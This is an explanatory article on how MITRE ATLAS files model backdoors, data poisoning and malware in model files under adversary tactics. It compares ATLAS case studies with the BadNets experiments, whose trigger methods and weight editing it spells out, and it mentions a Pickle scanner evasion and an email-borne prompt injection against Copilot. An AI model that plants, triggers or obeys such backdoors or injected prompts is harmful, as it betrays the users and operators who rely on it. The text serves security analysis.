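# Where MITRE ATLAS places model backdoors among adversary tactics

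## Model backdoors, and how ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics and techniques

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen input pattern or condition, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner intended, and ordinary testing shows no sign of the backdoor. Most research treats backdoors as attacks on training. Security teams may instead encounter them in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems that groups attack methods by the attacker's goal. The same attack can therefore fall into quite different categories under the two approaches.

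### A road-sign reader with a trigger

Suppose a company wants a classifier, a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, to identify road signs in photographs. It gathers 10,000 labeled photographs. An attacker who can add to the collection inserts 100 pictures of stop signs, each with a small white square pasted into the corner and the label "speed limit". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Most stop signs in the collection have no white square and are labeled correctly, so the model learns to identify them. It also learns that a white square means "speed limit", because that is the easiest way to fit the attacker's 100 pictures.

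The company tests the model on photographs it held back from training. None of them has a white square, so the accuracy looks fine and the company deploys the model. From then on, anyone who puts a white square in front of the camera can make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

The white square comes from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the entry for *backdoor pattern*, NIST's term for a trigger. A companion entry, *backdoor poisoning attack*, defines the attack as one that makes a model perform "an adversary-selected behaviour" on inputs that follow the pattern, so the attacker chooses both the trigger and the response.

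Data poisoning, which people often confuse with backdoors, means changing training data, labels or feedback so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker in the example used data poisoning to install a backdoor, but poisoning need not produce one. Baker Botts, a law firm, relays an example from NIST's work in which someone slips inappropriate language into a chatbot's training conversations, and the chatbot learns to treat it as normal and uses it with customers. This behavior needs no trigger, so a few test conversations might well expose it. A backdoor also doesn't require poisoned data, since an attacker with a finished model can edit the weights directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, lists backdoor poisoning separately from availability poisoning (which degrades a model generally), targeted poisoning (which changes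 its answers on a few particular inputs) and model poisoning (which tampers with the model itself).

Malware in a model file is different from a backdoor in the model's weights. People distribute a model as an artifact, a file or package that holds its weights, architecture and any bundled components. Some file formats, such as Python's Pickle, can also carry instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. An attacker who hides malware there can run code on the victim's machine, while the model's predictions may stay accurate. A backdoor in the weights needs no malicious code. In the road-sign example, the company's own software loads and runs the model as usual, and only the weights are compromised. A scanner that looks for malicious code would miss that backdoor, and a test of the model's predictions would miss malware in the file. An attacker can also put both in one package.

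### The life of a model

Whether an attack counts as an attack on training depends on the stage of a model's life at which it occurs. Developers first collect text, images or records from the web, customers or purchased datasets, and often pay people to label them. In training, they run an algorithm over this data to set the model's weights. For a large language model, this first round is long and expensive, and few organizations do it. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round on a smaller dataset, which adapts the model to a task or a style of answering. The developers then test the model and may publish it, by uploading the model itself to a public repository or by offering access over the internet. In deployment, somebody connects the model to an application and users send it inputs.

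Different organizations often handle different stages. One company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and uploads its version, and a third downloads that version and builds it into a product. The third company inherits whatever the first two did to the model and usually has no way to inspect it. The stages can also repeat, because many operators train the next version of a model on what users type into the deployed one.

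An attacker can plant a backdoor at almost any of these points. An outsider can put doctored pages where a data collector will find them, an intruder inside a company can alter the training data or the weights, and a third party can republish someone else's model with changes. An attacker can also swap the model inside an application already in use. All of these attacks leave the victim running a model with a hidden behavior, but only some interfere with training.

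### ATT&CK, and its offshoot for AI

ATLAS takes its form from MITRE ATT&CK, an older catalog of ordinary computer intrusions. MITRE is an American non-profit that does research for the government. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the MITRE staff paper on the catalog's design, traces it to an internal research program in which one team played the intruder on part of MITRE's own network and another tried to detect it. Both teams needed a shared list of what real intruders do. MITRE drew up the first version in 2013 and released it publicly in 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks alone, with separate catalogs for mobile devices and industrial control systems. Defenders use ATT&CK to find gaps in their monitoring, rehearse attacks and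 describe intrusions in common terms.

MITRE maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. The security company Trend Micro, in its Japanese-language introduction *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025), says ATLAS was published in 2021 and is based on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security groups. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Siemens and a dozen other organizations for contributions, and report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), suggests that software teams use it for threat modeling, which means working out in advance how somebody might attack a system. In September 2025, ATLAS held 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's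 *Updates* (2025). MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, the next month.

### Tactics state the goal

In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's goal at a given step. Strom and colleagues call the tactic the "why" of an action and the technique the "how". A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* illustrates the levels with stolen passwords. An intruder who wants credentials (the tactic) can dump them from the operating system (the technique), for example by reading the part of Windows that stores the system's secrets (the sub-technique).

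This is an odd use of the word "tactic", which ordinarily means a method. Bejtlich, in *Just what are “tactics”?*, complains that MITRE "really means 'goals'" and calls the usage an anomaly, though one too entrenched to change. The heading above a backdoor entry in ATLAS therefore gives the attacker's goal, and the entry itself describes the method.

When a single method can serve more than one goal, MITRE sometimes writes separate entries for it. Strom and colleagues give the example of deleting files, which falls under a Defense Evasion technique when it hides the intruder's tracks and a separate Impact technique when it destroys the victim's data. More often, MITRE keeps one entry and tags it with every tactic that applies. For example, scheduling a task on a computer can help an intruder stay there or gain higher permissions, so that technique is tagged with both tactics.

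ATLAS can also list one technique under several tactics. In its July 2026 data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists making an AI agent call one of its tools under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. It lists manipulating a model, the technique that mainly covers backdoors, under Persistence and AI Attack Staging.

Strom and colleagues ask ATT&CK's editors to consider whether reported use of a technique supports tagging it with a tactic, but where data is missing, the editors may also consider whether such a use is plausible. A tag is therefore best read as a judgment that a technique can serve a goal. It does not mean that every attacker who used the technique had that goal, or that MITRE knows of any who did.

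An ATLAS case study breaks an incident or a research exercise into a sequence of steps, each with a technique and a tactic. The catalog entry for a technique can list several possible goals, but for each step in a case study the editors have to choose the one that fits what the attacker was doing at that moment.

### The sixteen tactics, and whether their order is a timeline

MITRE displays ATLAS as a matrix with one column per tactic. The July 2026 data gives the columns this order:

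| Position | Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gather information about the AI system to plan an operation |
| 2 | Resource Development | Create, buy or steal what the operation needs |
| 3 | Initial Access | Gain a first foothold in the victim's system |
| 4 | AI Model Access | Get some access to a model, from sending it queries to knowing its internals |
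| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code hidden in AI artifacts or software |
| 6 | Persistence | Keep the foothold despite restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by AI-enabled security software |
| 9 | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| 10 | Discovery | Learn how the victim's AI environment is laid out |
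| 11 | Lateral Movement | Move through that environment to other systems |
| 12 | Collection | Gather AI artifacts and related information |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | Prepare the attack on the target model and tailor it |
| 14 | Command and Control | Communicate with compromised AI systems |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Steal AI artifacts or information |
| 16 | Impact | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or erode confidence in them |

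Fourteen of the sixteen ATLAS tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. MITRE created the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, for AI, so only one of the two tactics that cover model manipulation comes from ordinary network security. The catalogs have also begun to diverge. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, while the July ATLAS data still had a single Defense Evasion tactic.

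The tactics are listed like a timeline, from scouting to damage, but MITRE does not mean that attacks have to follow that order. In its FAQ, it calls ATT&CK's tactics "unordered" and adds that a single intrusion may not include all of them, since an attacker's goals change along the way. AttackIQ's *Mapping the Minds of Your Cyber Adversaries* describes ATT&CK's columns as following the general chronological order in which attacks develop, an order that MITRE took from earlier models of an attack's phases.

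That answer concerns ATT&CK, but ATLAS's own definitions also make it hard to read the columns as a strict timeline. AI Attack Staging is the thirteenth column, and the ten before it mostly describe what an attacker does inside a victim's network. Yet MITRE says this tactic includes training proxy models (stand-ins on which an attacker can practice) and poisoning the target model, and that attackers can do some of this work offline. Someone who tampers with a public dataset may finish months before the victim downloads it, and so before Initial Access, the third column. A backdoor's column therefore doesn't show when in an attack it was created, so readers need a case study for the actual order of events.

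### What the maturity labels measure

Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has also carried a label for the strength of the evidence behind it. As MITRE defines the labels, Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise (a friendly attack that tests defenses) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. Realized means a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

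These labels reflect how much evidence MITRE has on file, though they are easy to misread as ratings of difficulty. In the July 2026 data, reading a target company's technical blog is rated only Feasible, although anyone with a browser can do it. Acquiring public AI artifacts is rated Realized, while the narrower entry for acquiring public datasets is rated Demonstrated. When a technique belongs to two tactics, the data attaches the label to the technique, not to each pairing of technique and tactic. One real incident is enough to make a technique Realized, and the matrix then shows that label under both tactics, even if the attacker had only one of the goals in mind.

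### Two questions about one attack

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues instead classify an attack by the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage at which the attacker mounts it, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. "Goals" here means the properties of the system that the attacker wants to violate, such as its integrity or its users' privacy, and keeping a foothold is not among them. The draft successor of November 9, 2026, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), keeps the life-cycle stage as one of its main divisions, and backdoors have usually been classed as training-stage attacks.

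Someone filing the road-sign attack in ATLAS has to ask why the attacker doctored the 100 photographs, while a researcher asks when the attacker corrupted the model.

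## Where ATLAS files each backdoor technique, and why

In the July 2026 ATLAS data, MITRE spreads model backdoors over five entries under four tactics. The right entry depends on what the attacker is doing: changing a model, changing its training data, publishing the result, getting it into the victim's system, or triggering the backdoor.

| Entry | Number | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate AI Model | AML.T0018 | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Realized |
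| Sub-technique: Poison AI Model | AML.T0018.000 | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated |
| Sub-technique: Modify AI Model Architecture | AML.T0018.001 | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated |
| Sub-technique: Embed Malware | AML.T0018.002 | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Realized |
| Sub-technique: Modify Prompt Construction Logic | AML.T0018.003 | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated |
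| Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 | Persistence | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | AML.T0043.004 | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | AML.T0115 | Resource Development | Realized |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | AML.T0010 | Initial Access | Realized |

### Changing the model

The main entry is Manipulate AI Model, which MITRE defines as changing a model artifact or its bundled components to alter the system's behavior, introduce malicious code or "establish persistent malicious functionality". A manipulated artifact may behave as expected under ordinary conditions and behave maliciously only for selected inputs, contexts or deployment conditions. This is nearly the definition of a backdoor, although the word does not appear. The four sub-techniques differ in which part of the artifact the attacker changes.

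Poison AI Model covers changes to a model's weights. The attacker can edit the weights directly, fine-tune the model, train it on poisoned data or interfere with its training in some other way. MITRE does not require a trigger, and the changes can affect only certain categories, topics or facts, or reduce the model's performance in general.

Modify AI Model Architecture covers changes to the network's structure. An attacker might remove the model's ability to predict certain classes, or add operations that waste computing power. They can also insert a second network that changes the model's behavior depending on the input, which MITRE describes as "effectively creating a backdoor". The original weights can stay unchanged.

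Embed Malware covers malicious code hidden in a model file, which is separate from any backdoor in the weights.

MITRE added the fourth sub-technique, Modify Prompt Construction Logic, on July 31, 2026. Before a chat program passes a user's words to a language model, it runs them through a template that adds standing instructions and marks who wrote each piece of text. Some file formats, such as GGUF, can package this template with the model's weights. An attacker who edits the template can insert instructions into all conversations, or only some, without changing the weights.

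MITRE gives Manipulate AI Model a maturity rating of Realized, but Embed Malware is the only one of its four sub-techniques with that rating. MITRE rates Poison AI Model only as Demonstrated, so it has no real-world incident on file for that sub-technique. The real-world evidence for the main entry is therefore evidence of malware in model files, and the Realized rating does not show that criminals have used backdoored models.

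### Changing the training data

Training Data Poisoning covers the samples a model learns from, their labels, the feedback people give it and the process that collects them. MITRE lists a backdoor "activated by specific inputs" as one possible result, alongside targeted errors, biased or unsafe behavior and poor performance. MITRE also rates this technique Realized, but again not because of backdoors. In the real incidents on file, users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot abusive language and somebody fed junk samples to a malware-scanning platform, and neither incident involved a trigger.

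Training Data Poisoning overlaps with Poison AI Model, which includes training a model on poisoned data. MITRE does not explain where one ends and the other starts, but the case studies suggest that it depends on whether the attacker has the model. In all three that use Training Data Poisoning, the attacker supplies data and someone else trains the model, while in all seven that use Manipulate AI Model, the attacker has the model itself. No case study uses both techniques.

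### Delivering the backdoor and setting it off

Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts covers an attacker putting a doctored dataset, model or agent tool (software that an AI agent can call) where others will find it. MITRE rates publishing models and agent tools as Realized and publishing datasets as Demonstrated. AI Supply Chain Compromise covers the victim taking in one of these artifacts. It also covers hardware, AI software and the registries where companies keep container images, which are packaged copies of an application with everything it needs to run.

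MITRE notes in the supply-chain entry that the attacker will sometimes need "secondary access" to carry out the attack. With a backdoor, this would often mean a way to get the trigger into the model's input. For example, an attacker who has put a backdoored road-sign classifier into a car still has to get the trigger, a white square, in front of the car's camera.

That last act is Insert Backdoor Trigger, which means adding the trigger to an input that the finished model receives. MITRE lists this entry only for predictive AI, the category that includes classifiers, but lists Poison AI Model for predictive, generative and agentic AI. So an analyst recording a backdoored language model can file the planting of the backdoor under Poison AI Model but has no matching entry for the phrase that activates it. The one case study in which a phrase activates hidden instructions in a language model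 involves a doctored chat template, and MITRE recorded that activation as a form of prompt injection, under Execution.

### The road-sign attack in the matrix

Suppose the attacker from the road-sign example posts the 100 doctored photographs as part of a public dataset, and the company downloads it. ATLAS files the posting under Resource Development and the download under Initial Access. The effect on the company's training is Training Data Poisoning, under Persistence. Adding the white square to what the camera sees is AI Attack Staging. The wrong answer falls under Evade AI Model, which MITRE files under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. Impact seems to fit best here.

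Now suppose the attacker trains the classifier on the same photographs and uploads the finished model, which the company downloads and uses. The uploading and downloading fall under the same tactics as before, but nobody has poisoned the company's training data. The attacker has instead used Manipulate AI Model, probably under AI Attack Staging, since the work happens before the company is involved. The two models could have identical weights and respond to the same white square, but planting the backdoor would go under Persistence in the first version and AI Attack Staging in the second.

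MITRE attaches its recommended defenses to techniques, not tactics, so readers who find the right technique get the same advice whichever tactic they started from. For Poison AI Model, MITRE suggests making controlled changes to a model's weights to see whether they introduce targeted or lasting behavior, then improving the checks on where models come from and the ability to roll back to an earlier version. For Training Data Poisoning, it suggests putting controlled poisoned records or triggers into a realistic data pipeline.

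The tactic matters more when a security team uses the matrix to decide where to look. A team that reads only the Persistence column will think of backdoors as something an intruder leaves behind, while one that reads only the AI Attack Staging column will think of them as something an attacker prepares elsewhere, beyond the reach of the team's monitoring.

### How the entries changed

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and other organizations released in October 2020. That matrix listed a pre-trained model with a backdoor under Initial Access, so it treated the doctored model as the attacker's way in.

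By 2022, ATLAS had an entry called Backdoor ML Model. It described a backdoored model as a "persistent artifact on the victim system", which is probably MITRE's plainest explanation for the Persistence label. On this view, the attacker leaves an altered file that stays on the victim's machines.

In 2025, MITRE renamed the entry to Manipulate AI Model and widened it beyond backdoors, adding the sub-technique for embedded malware that April. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalog of defensive measures, reproduces ATLAS entries, and its copy of this one is worded differently from the July 2026 data. In D3FEND's copy of *Manipulate AI Model*, manipulation gives the attacker "a persistent change in the system". The copy is undated, but it mentions embedded malware, so it presumably dates from between the 2025 changes and the July 2026 revision.

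The July 2026 text weakens the claim again. In the D3FEND copy, persistence is a consequence of any manipulation, but MITRE now treats lasting malicious functionality as one of several goals an attacker may have. The newer wording better suits an entry with two tactics, because if every manipulated model were persistent by nature, a case study would have little reason to record the manipulation under any tactic other than persistence.

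Training Data Poisoning changed more. D3FEND still lists it under an older name, *Poison Training Data*. MITRE's definition under that name says the attacker uses poisoned data to embed a vulnerability, which is later activated by inputs containing a backdoor trigger. Read literally, this made every poisoning attack a backdoor attack, which is hard to reconcile with the Tay incident. The July revision made backdoors one of several possible outcomes.

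The same revision removed training-data poisoning from Resource Development, leaving it only under Persistence. The same day, MITRE added a new entry to Resource Development, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which covers both making a poisoned dataset and distributing it. MITRE also dropped its older, separate entries for publishing poisoned datasets and publishing poisoned models.

MITRE does not explain this change, but the new wording makes the likely reason fairly clear. Under the Datasets sub-technique of the publishing entry, MITRE writes that a victim who uses such a dataset "may be affected by" Training Data Poisoning. ATLAS now has separate entries for the attacker's preparation and its effect on the victim's training. For models, a single entry still covers both an attacker who tampers with a model on their own systems and one who does so inside the victim's network. Only the tactic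 distinguishes the two cases.

### What the tactic definitions explain

MITRE does not justify each filing separately, but its definitions of the two tactics explain most of the filings in the table. Under Persistence, MITRE mentions leaving behind modified artifacts "such as poisoned training data or manipulated AI models". Under AI Attack Staging, its examples are training proxy models, poisoning the target model and crafting adversarial data.

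The examples for both Persistence and AI Attack Staging include manipulated models, and MITRE files Manipulate AI Model under both tactics. No other technique in the July data has both. Poisoned training data is an example only for Persistence, and MITRE files Training Data Poisoning only there. Insert Backdoor Trigger belongs to the wider technique of crafting adversarial data, which is an example only for AI Attack Staging, so MITRE files Insert Backdoor Trigger only under that tactic.

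These definitions seem to be older than the entries they govern and to have changed less. D3FEND's copies, MITRE's *Persistence* and *AI Attack Staging*, match the July 2026 wording. The Persistence definition still contains the phrase "modified ML artifacts", although MITRE has changed "ML" to "AI" in the names of the techniques. So the July revision, which took poisoned data out of Resource Development, brought the entry closer to an existing definition.

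Model backdoors fit the definition of Persistence less neatly. Persistence means keeping access, but a backdoor in an image classifier lets the attacker get a chosen answer from the model rather than log in to a system. How far this counts as access is hard to say and depends partly on what the model controls and whether the backdoor lasts after the owner retrains the model.

Still, MITRE uses Persistence loosely elsewhere in ATLAS. Several of the tactic's nine techniques involve text rather than software. For example, an attacker can plant false memories in a chatbot or put malicious instructions into a database that an AI assistant searches for answers. In one exercise, researchers from the security company Zenity emailed a malicious prompt to a user whose Microsoft Copilot assistant automatically indexed incoming mail. MITRE recorded this as persistence because the prompt would run whenever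 the assistant retrieved the email.

If persistence can mean influence that keeps coming back, a backdoored model is a good example, because it will still respond to the trigger after the owner restarts the server and changes every password. This reading of persistence is an inference from how MITRE labels other attacks, and it stretches the tactic's definition, which refers to keeping "access to systems".

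AI Attack Staging has the opposite difficulty. MITRE describes it as using knowledge of and access to the target system to tailor the attack. This fits an attacker who studies a particular company's classifier and then tampers with it. It fits less well when someone tampers with a popular public model and waits for people to download it, because there is no particular target system yet. The tactic's examples include poisoning a model, so they cover this case, but the general description only partly fits it.

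### Parallels in ordinary intrusions

Comparison with ATT&CK is another way to reconstruct the reasoning, since ATLAS borrowed the Persistence, Initial Access and Resource Development tactics from it. MITRE gives the number of the corresponding ATT&CK technique for many ATLAS entries, but gives none for the entries in the table above or for the AI Attack Staging tactic. The comparisons here are therefore inferences, not MITRE's own mappings.

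The closest ATT&CK technique is probably Implant Internal Image, which is listed under Persistence. Companies that run software in the cloud often start each new server from a stored image. If an intruder hides malicious code in that image, losing one server matters little, because its replacement will also contain the code. Similarly, if an intruder replaces a model in a company's internal registry with a doctored copy, every application that later loads the model will get the doctored one.

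Compromise Host Software Binary, also under Persistence, covers a similar method on a single machine. The intruder replaces an existing program, such as a remote-login tool, with an altered version that works normally but also lets the intruder back in. A backdoored model likewise does its ordinary job, so its users see no reason to remove it.

In both parallels, the attacker has already broken in. They therefore support the Persistence label for an intruder who alters a model inside the victim's systems, but not for an outsider who doctors a model and uploads it to a public site, since the outsider has no foothold to keep. The better ATT&CK comparison for the outsider's attack is Supply Chain Compromise, under Initial Access, in which an attacker tampers with a product before it reaches the customer. ATLAS has its own version of that technique and also places it under Initial Access.

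Together, these suggest that a doctored model should be filed under Persistence when an intruder plants it in a system they have already entered, and under AI Attack Staging when an attacker prepares it outside the system. In the second case, Initial Access should be recorded separately once the model reaches the victim. MITRE has not published such a rule, but it would explain the double filing, and the case studies could be used to test it.

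### Two malicious models on Hugging Face

Only one of the seven case studies that involve manipulating a model has an attacker who was neither a researcher nor hypothetical. In that case, the security company ReversingLabs found malware in two models on Hugging Face, a large public repository of AI models. MITRE records this in six steps as case AML.CS0031.

The attacker first put malware into a model stored as a Pickle file. MITRE calls this step Embed Malware and files it under the AI Attack Staging tactic. The attacker then uploaded the model, which MITRE files under Resource Development. According to MITRE, the attacker did not try to pass either model off as a popular legitimate one.

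Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses to flag malicious models, missed these two, and MITRE records this as Defense Evasion. The scanner failed because the files were broken and could not be fully unpacked. ReversingLabs confirmed that the malware ran anyway. A computer carries out the instructions in a Pickle file in order as it reads them, so code near the beginning can run before the computer reaches the damaged part.

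The last three steps describe what would happen to a victim. A user who relied on the repository would have a compromised supply chain (Initial Access), and loading the model would run the malware (Execution). The malware was a reverse shell, a program that makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and accept commands from it (Command and Control). MITRE describes the first two of these steps conditionally, and the steps do not identify anyone who loaded either model.

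This is a poor example of a model backdoor, because the steps don't describe any change to the models' predictions and the only trigger is somebody opening the file. But it illustrates well how the tactic labels work. A reverse shell gives an attacker access to a computer. If the victim's software loads the model each time it starts, the malware will run again after every restart and restore that access. This fits MITRE's definition of Persistence much better than a misread stop sign does. MITRE nevertheless chose AI Attack Staging, apparently because the step describes the attacker building the file, not what the file later does on somebody's computer.

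### Which tactic the case studies record

Of the 68 case studies in the July 2026 data, seven contain a total of nine steps that use Manipulate AI Model or one of its sub-techniques. MITRE files six of those steps under the AI Attack Staging tactic and three under Persistence.

| Case | Sub-technique | Tactic recorded | Had the attacker already entered the victim's system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inside a mobile app (CS0013) | Modify AI Model Architecture | Persistence | No |
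| PoisonGPT, a doctored public language model (CS0019) | Poison AI Model | AI Attack Staging | No |
| Fake company page on Hugging Face (CS0027) | Embed Malware | AI Attack Staging | No |
| The same case, at a later step | Poison AI Model | AI Attack Staging | Yes |
| Exposed container registries (CS0028) | Poison AI Model | Persistence | Yes |
| The same case, at the next step | Modify AI Model Architecture | Persistence | Yes |
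| Malicious models on Hugging Face (CS0031) | Embed Malware | AI Attack Staging | No |
| Doctored chat template (CS0064) | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | AI Attack Staging | No |
| Malware under abandoned Hugging Face names (CS0065) | Embed Malware | AI Attack Staging | No |

The last column shows whether an Initial Access step comes earlier in the sequence. Going by that column, the proposed rule is correct for seven of the nine steps. ATLAS files the container-registry steps, where the researchers already had access to companies' private storage, under Persistence. It files most of the steps that happen outside a victim's systems under AI Attack Staging.

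The mobile-app case is one of the two exceptions. The researchers took an app from a public store, altered the model inside it and repackaged the app. MITRE records the alteration as Persistence, although the app reaches a victim's phone two steps later. Persistence means keeping a foothold, and the attacker does not have one yet. The label makes sense only if it describes what the altered model will do once it is on the phone.

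The other exception runs the opposite way, with MITRE choosing AI Attack Staging where Persistence would have been reasonable. In the fake-company case, a researcher set up a Hugging Face page that looked like a real company's, and employees uploaded private models to it. The researcher put malware in one of the models and got a connection into the company's environment when somebody loaded it. MITRE records the poisoning of a model with false facts after that step, when the researcher already had a foothold to keep. It may have chosen AI Attack Staging because the researcher demonstrated the poisoning on Llama 2, a public model, and not on anything belonging to the company.

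The first step in that case also shows how similar two steps with different labels can be. The researcher altered a model that the company's own staff had uploaded, then put it back for them to load. The container-registry case describes something very similar, in which an attacker could alter a model in a company's storage and push it back under the same name. MITRE labeled one AI Attack Staging and the other Persistence. The difference is that the victim owned one storage area and only appeared to own the other.

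A simpler pattern in the table has nothing to do with footholds. Changes to a model's architecture are always labeled Persistence, and embedded malware is always labeled AI Attack Staging. Guessing Persistence for architecture changes and AI Attack Staging for everything else matches eight of the nine labels, one more than the foothold rule does. It is hard to think of a reason why MITRE would want this pattern, and with so few cases it could easily be an accident. But it is a reason not to read too much into the foothold explanation, even though that explanation is better motivated. Two of the three Persistence labels also come from a single case, in which the manipulation is something an attacker "could" do, not something the researchers did.

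MITRE records Training Data Poisoning three times, in the cases of Tay, the malware-scanning platform and a set of expired web domains, and labels it Persistence each time. The editors had no other tactic to choose, because the technique has had only one since the July revision. The sequence for the expired-domains case has no Initial Access step, and the Persistence label there applies to poisoned data that an attacker would create before anybody had downloaded it.

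Across both techniques, the catalog has twelve relevant steps, six under each tactic, so ATLAS has as many examples for calling backdoors "a persistence technique" as for calling them "a staging technique". Most of these examples are not backdoors in the strict sense. Three are malware in model files, and several others are false facts or general poisoning with no trigger. Only the mobile-app model and the chat template clearly have a hidden behavior triggered by a chosen input, and their makers added it without retraining the model. None of the twelve steps describes a model that, like the road-sign classifier, learned its trigger from poisoned training data.

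## Why researchers call backdoors training-time attacks

Most researchers study backdoors that a model learns from doctored examples, the kind missing from MITRE's case studies. The attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) became the standard example, and Vassilev and colleagues call it the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, trace backdoors in neural networks to 2013 but say the subject took off with *BadNets* and two other papers from about the same time.

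### A trainer who works for the attacker

In 2017, training a good image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors. People who needed one often paid a cloud company to train it, or downloaded a finished model and adapted it. Gu and colleagues described an attack scenario for each of these practices.

When a user outsources training, they send the trainer the training data and their chosen network architecture, and the trainer returns the weights. The user then measures the model's accuracy on labeled examples that the trainer never sees, and rejects the model if it scores too low. A malicious trainer therefore has to keep accuracy high on those examples while making the model go wrong whenever the trigger is present. The trainer also cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, because the user would notice the changed architecture, so one set of weights has to produce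 both behaviors.

In the download scenario, the attacker puts a backdoored model in an online repository and never deals with the user. The user retrains part of the model for a new task (transfer learning), and the attacker hopes the backdoor survives.

BadNets, the founding paper by Gu and colleagues, lets the attacker do almost anything during training. The attacker can add examples, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the weights by hand. The paper mostly uses poisoned data, but that is only one of these options. Researchers call this a training-time attack because the attacker controls the model while somebody is making it.

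### Digits and stop signs

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images and brightened one pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They gave the copies false labels, added them to the training set and trained an ordinary network on the result.

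In one version of the attack, the trigger was a lit pixel that made the network read one particular digit as another. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of digits. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. The network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. In a harder version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up.

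The researchers then tested the attack on a system that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Its dataset had 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attacker labeled stop signs with one of these stickers as "speed limit".

| Experiment | Honest model, clean images | Backdoored model, clean images | Backdoored model, triggered images |
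|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each read as the next one up | 0.50% error | 0.48% error | 0.56% error |
| Stop signs, yellow square | 10.0% error | 10.7% error | 9.7% error |
| Stop signs, bomb | 10.0% error | 12.9% error | 5.8% error |
| Stop signs, flower | 10.0% error | 9.8% error | 6.3% error |

An error in the last column means the model did not output the attacker's label, so a low figure there is good for the attacker. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The backdoored model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

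The bomb is less impressive than the other stickers. Its backdoor lowered the model's average accuracy on clean images by 2.9 points, and accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who compared this model with one without the backdoor, checking each type of sign separately, might have become suspicious, but users who outsource training usually have no such model for comparison.

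For the digits, the attack still worked when doctored images made up only 10% of the training set. A trainer who holds the whole set can add that many images much more easily than an outsider can.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

To test the download scenario, Gu and colleagues adapted the backdoored American model to Swedish signs, as a user might. They kept the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features such as edges and patches of color, and retrained the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs.

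The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from an American one without a backdoor. With the trigger present, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other model's fell only to 70.2%. So the backdoor survived but was weaker. Gu and colleagues seem to have started from a version of the American model whose trigger produced random wrong answers, and that version labeled only 1.3% of triggered images correctly.

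The abstract of *BadNets* reports a larger drop in accuracy, 25%, from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the American model that became active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights leading into them by a factor of up to 100 before passing the model on. With a factor of 20, the Swedish model scored 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones, about 25 points below the backdoor-free model on the same triggered images. The best-known transfer result in the founding paper therefore relied partly on editing weights by hand after training.

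Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained such models. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, listed 39 of them. Twenty-two linked pages lacked a checksum, which is a short code for verifying that a file is the one its maker published. One popular model did not match its checksum, and none of its 24 comments mentioned this.

### Two losses in one sum

Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the labels. A backdoor adds a second loss to the first. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses this form, with a weight on the backdoor term. Written out for a classifier, the attacker looks for the weights θ that minimize

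Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + λ Σ ℓ(f(x ⊕ t; θ), y*)

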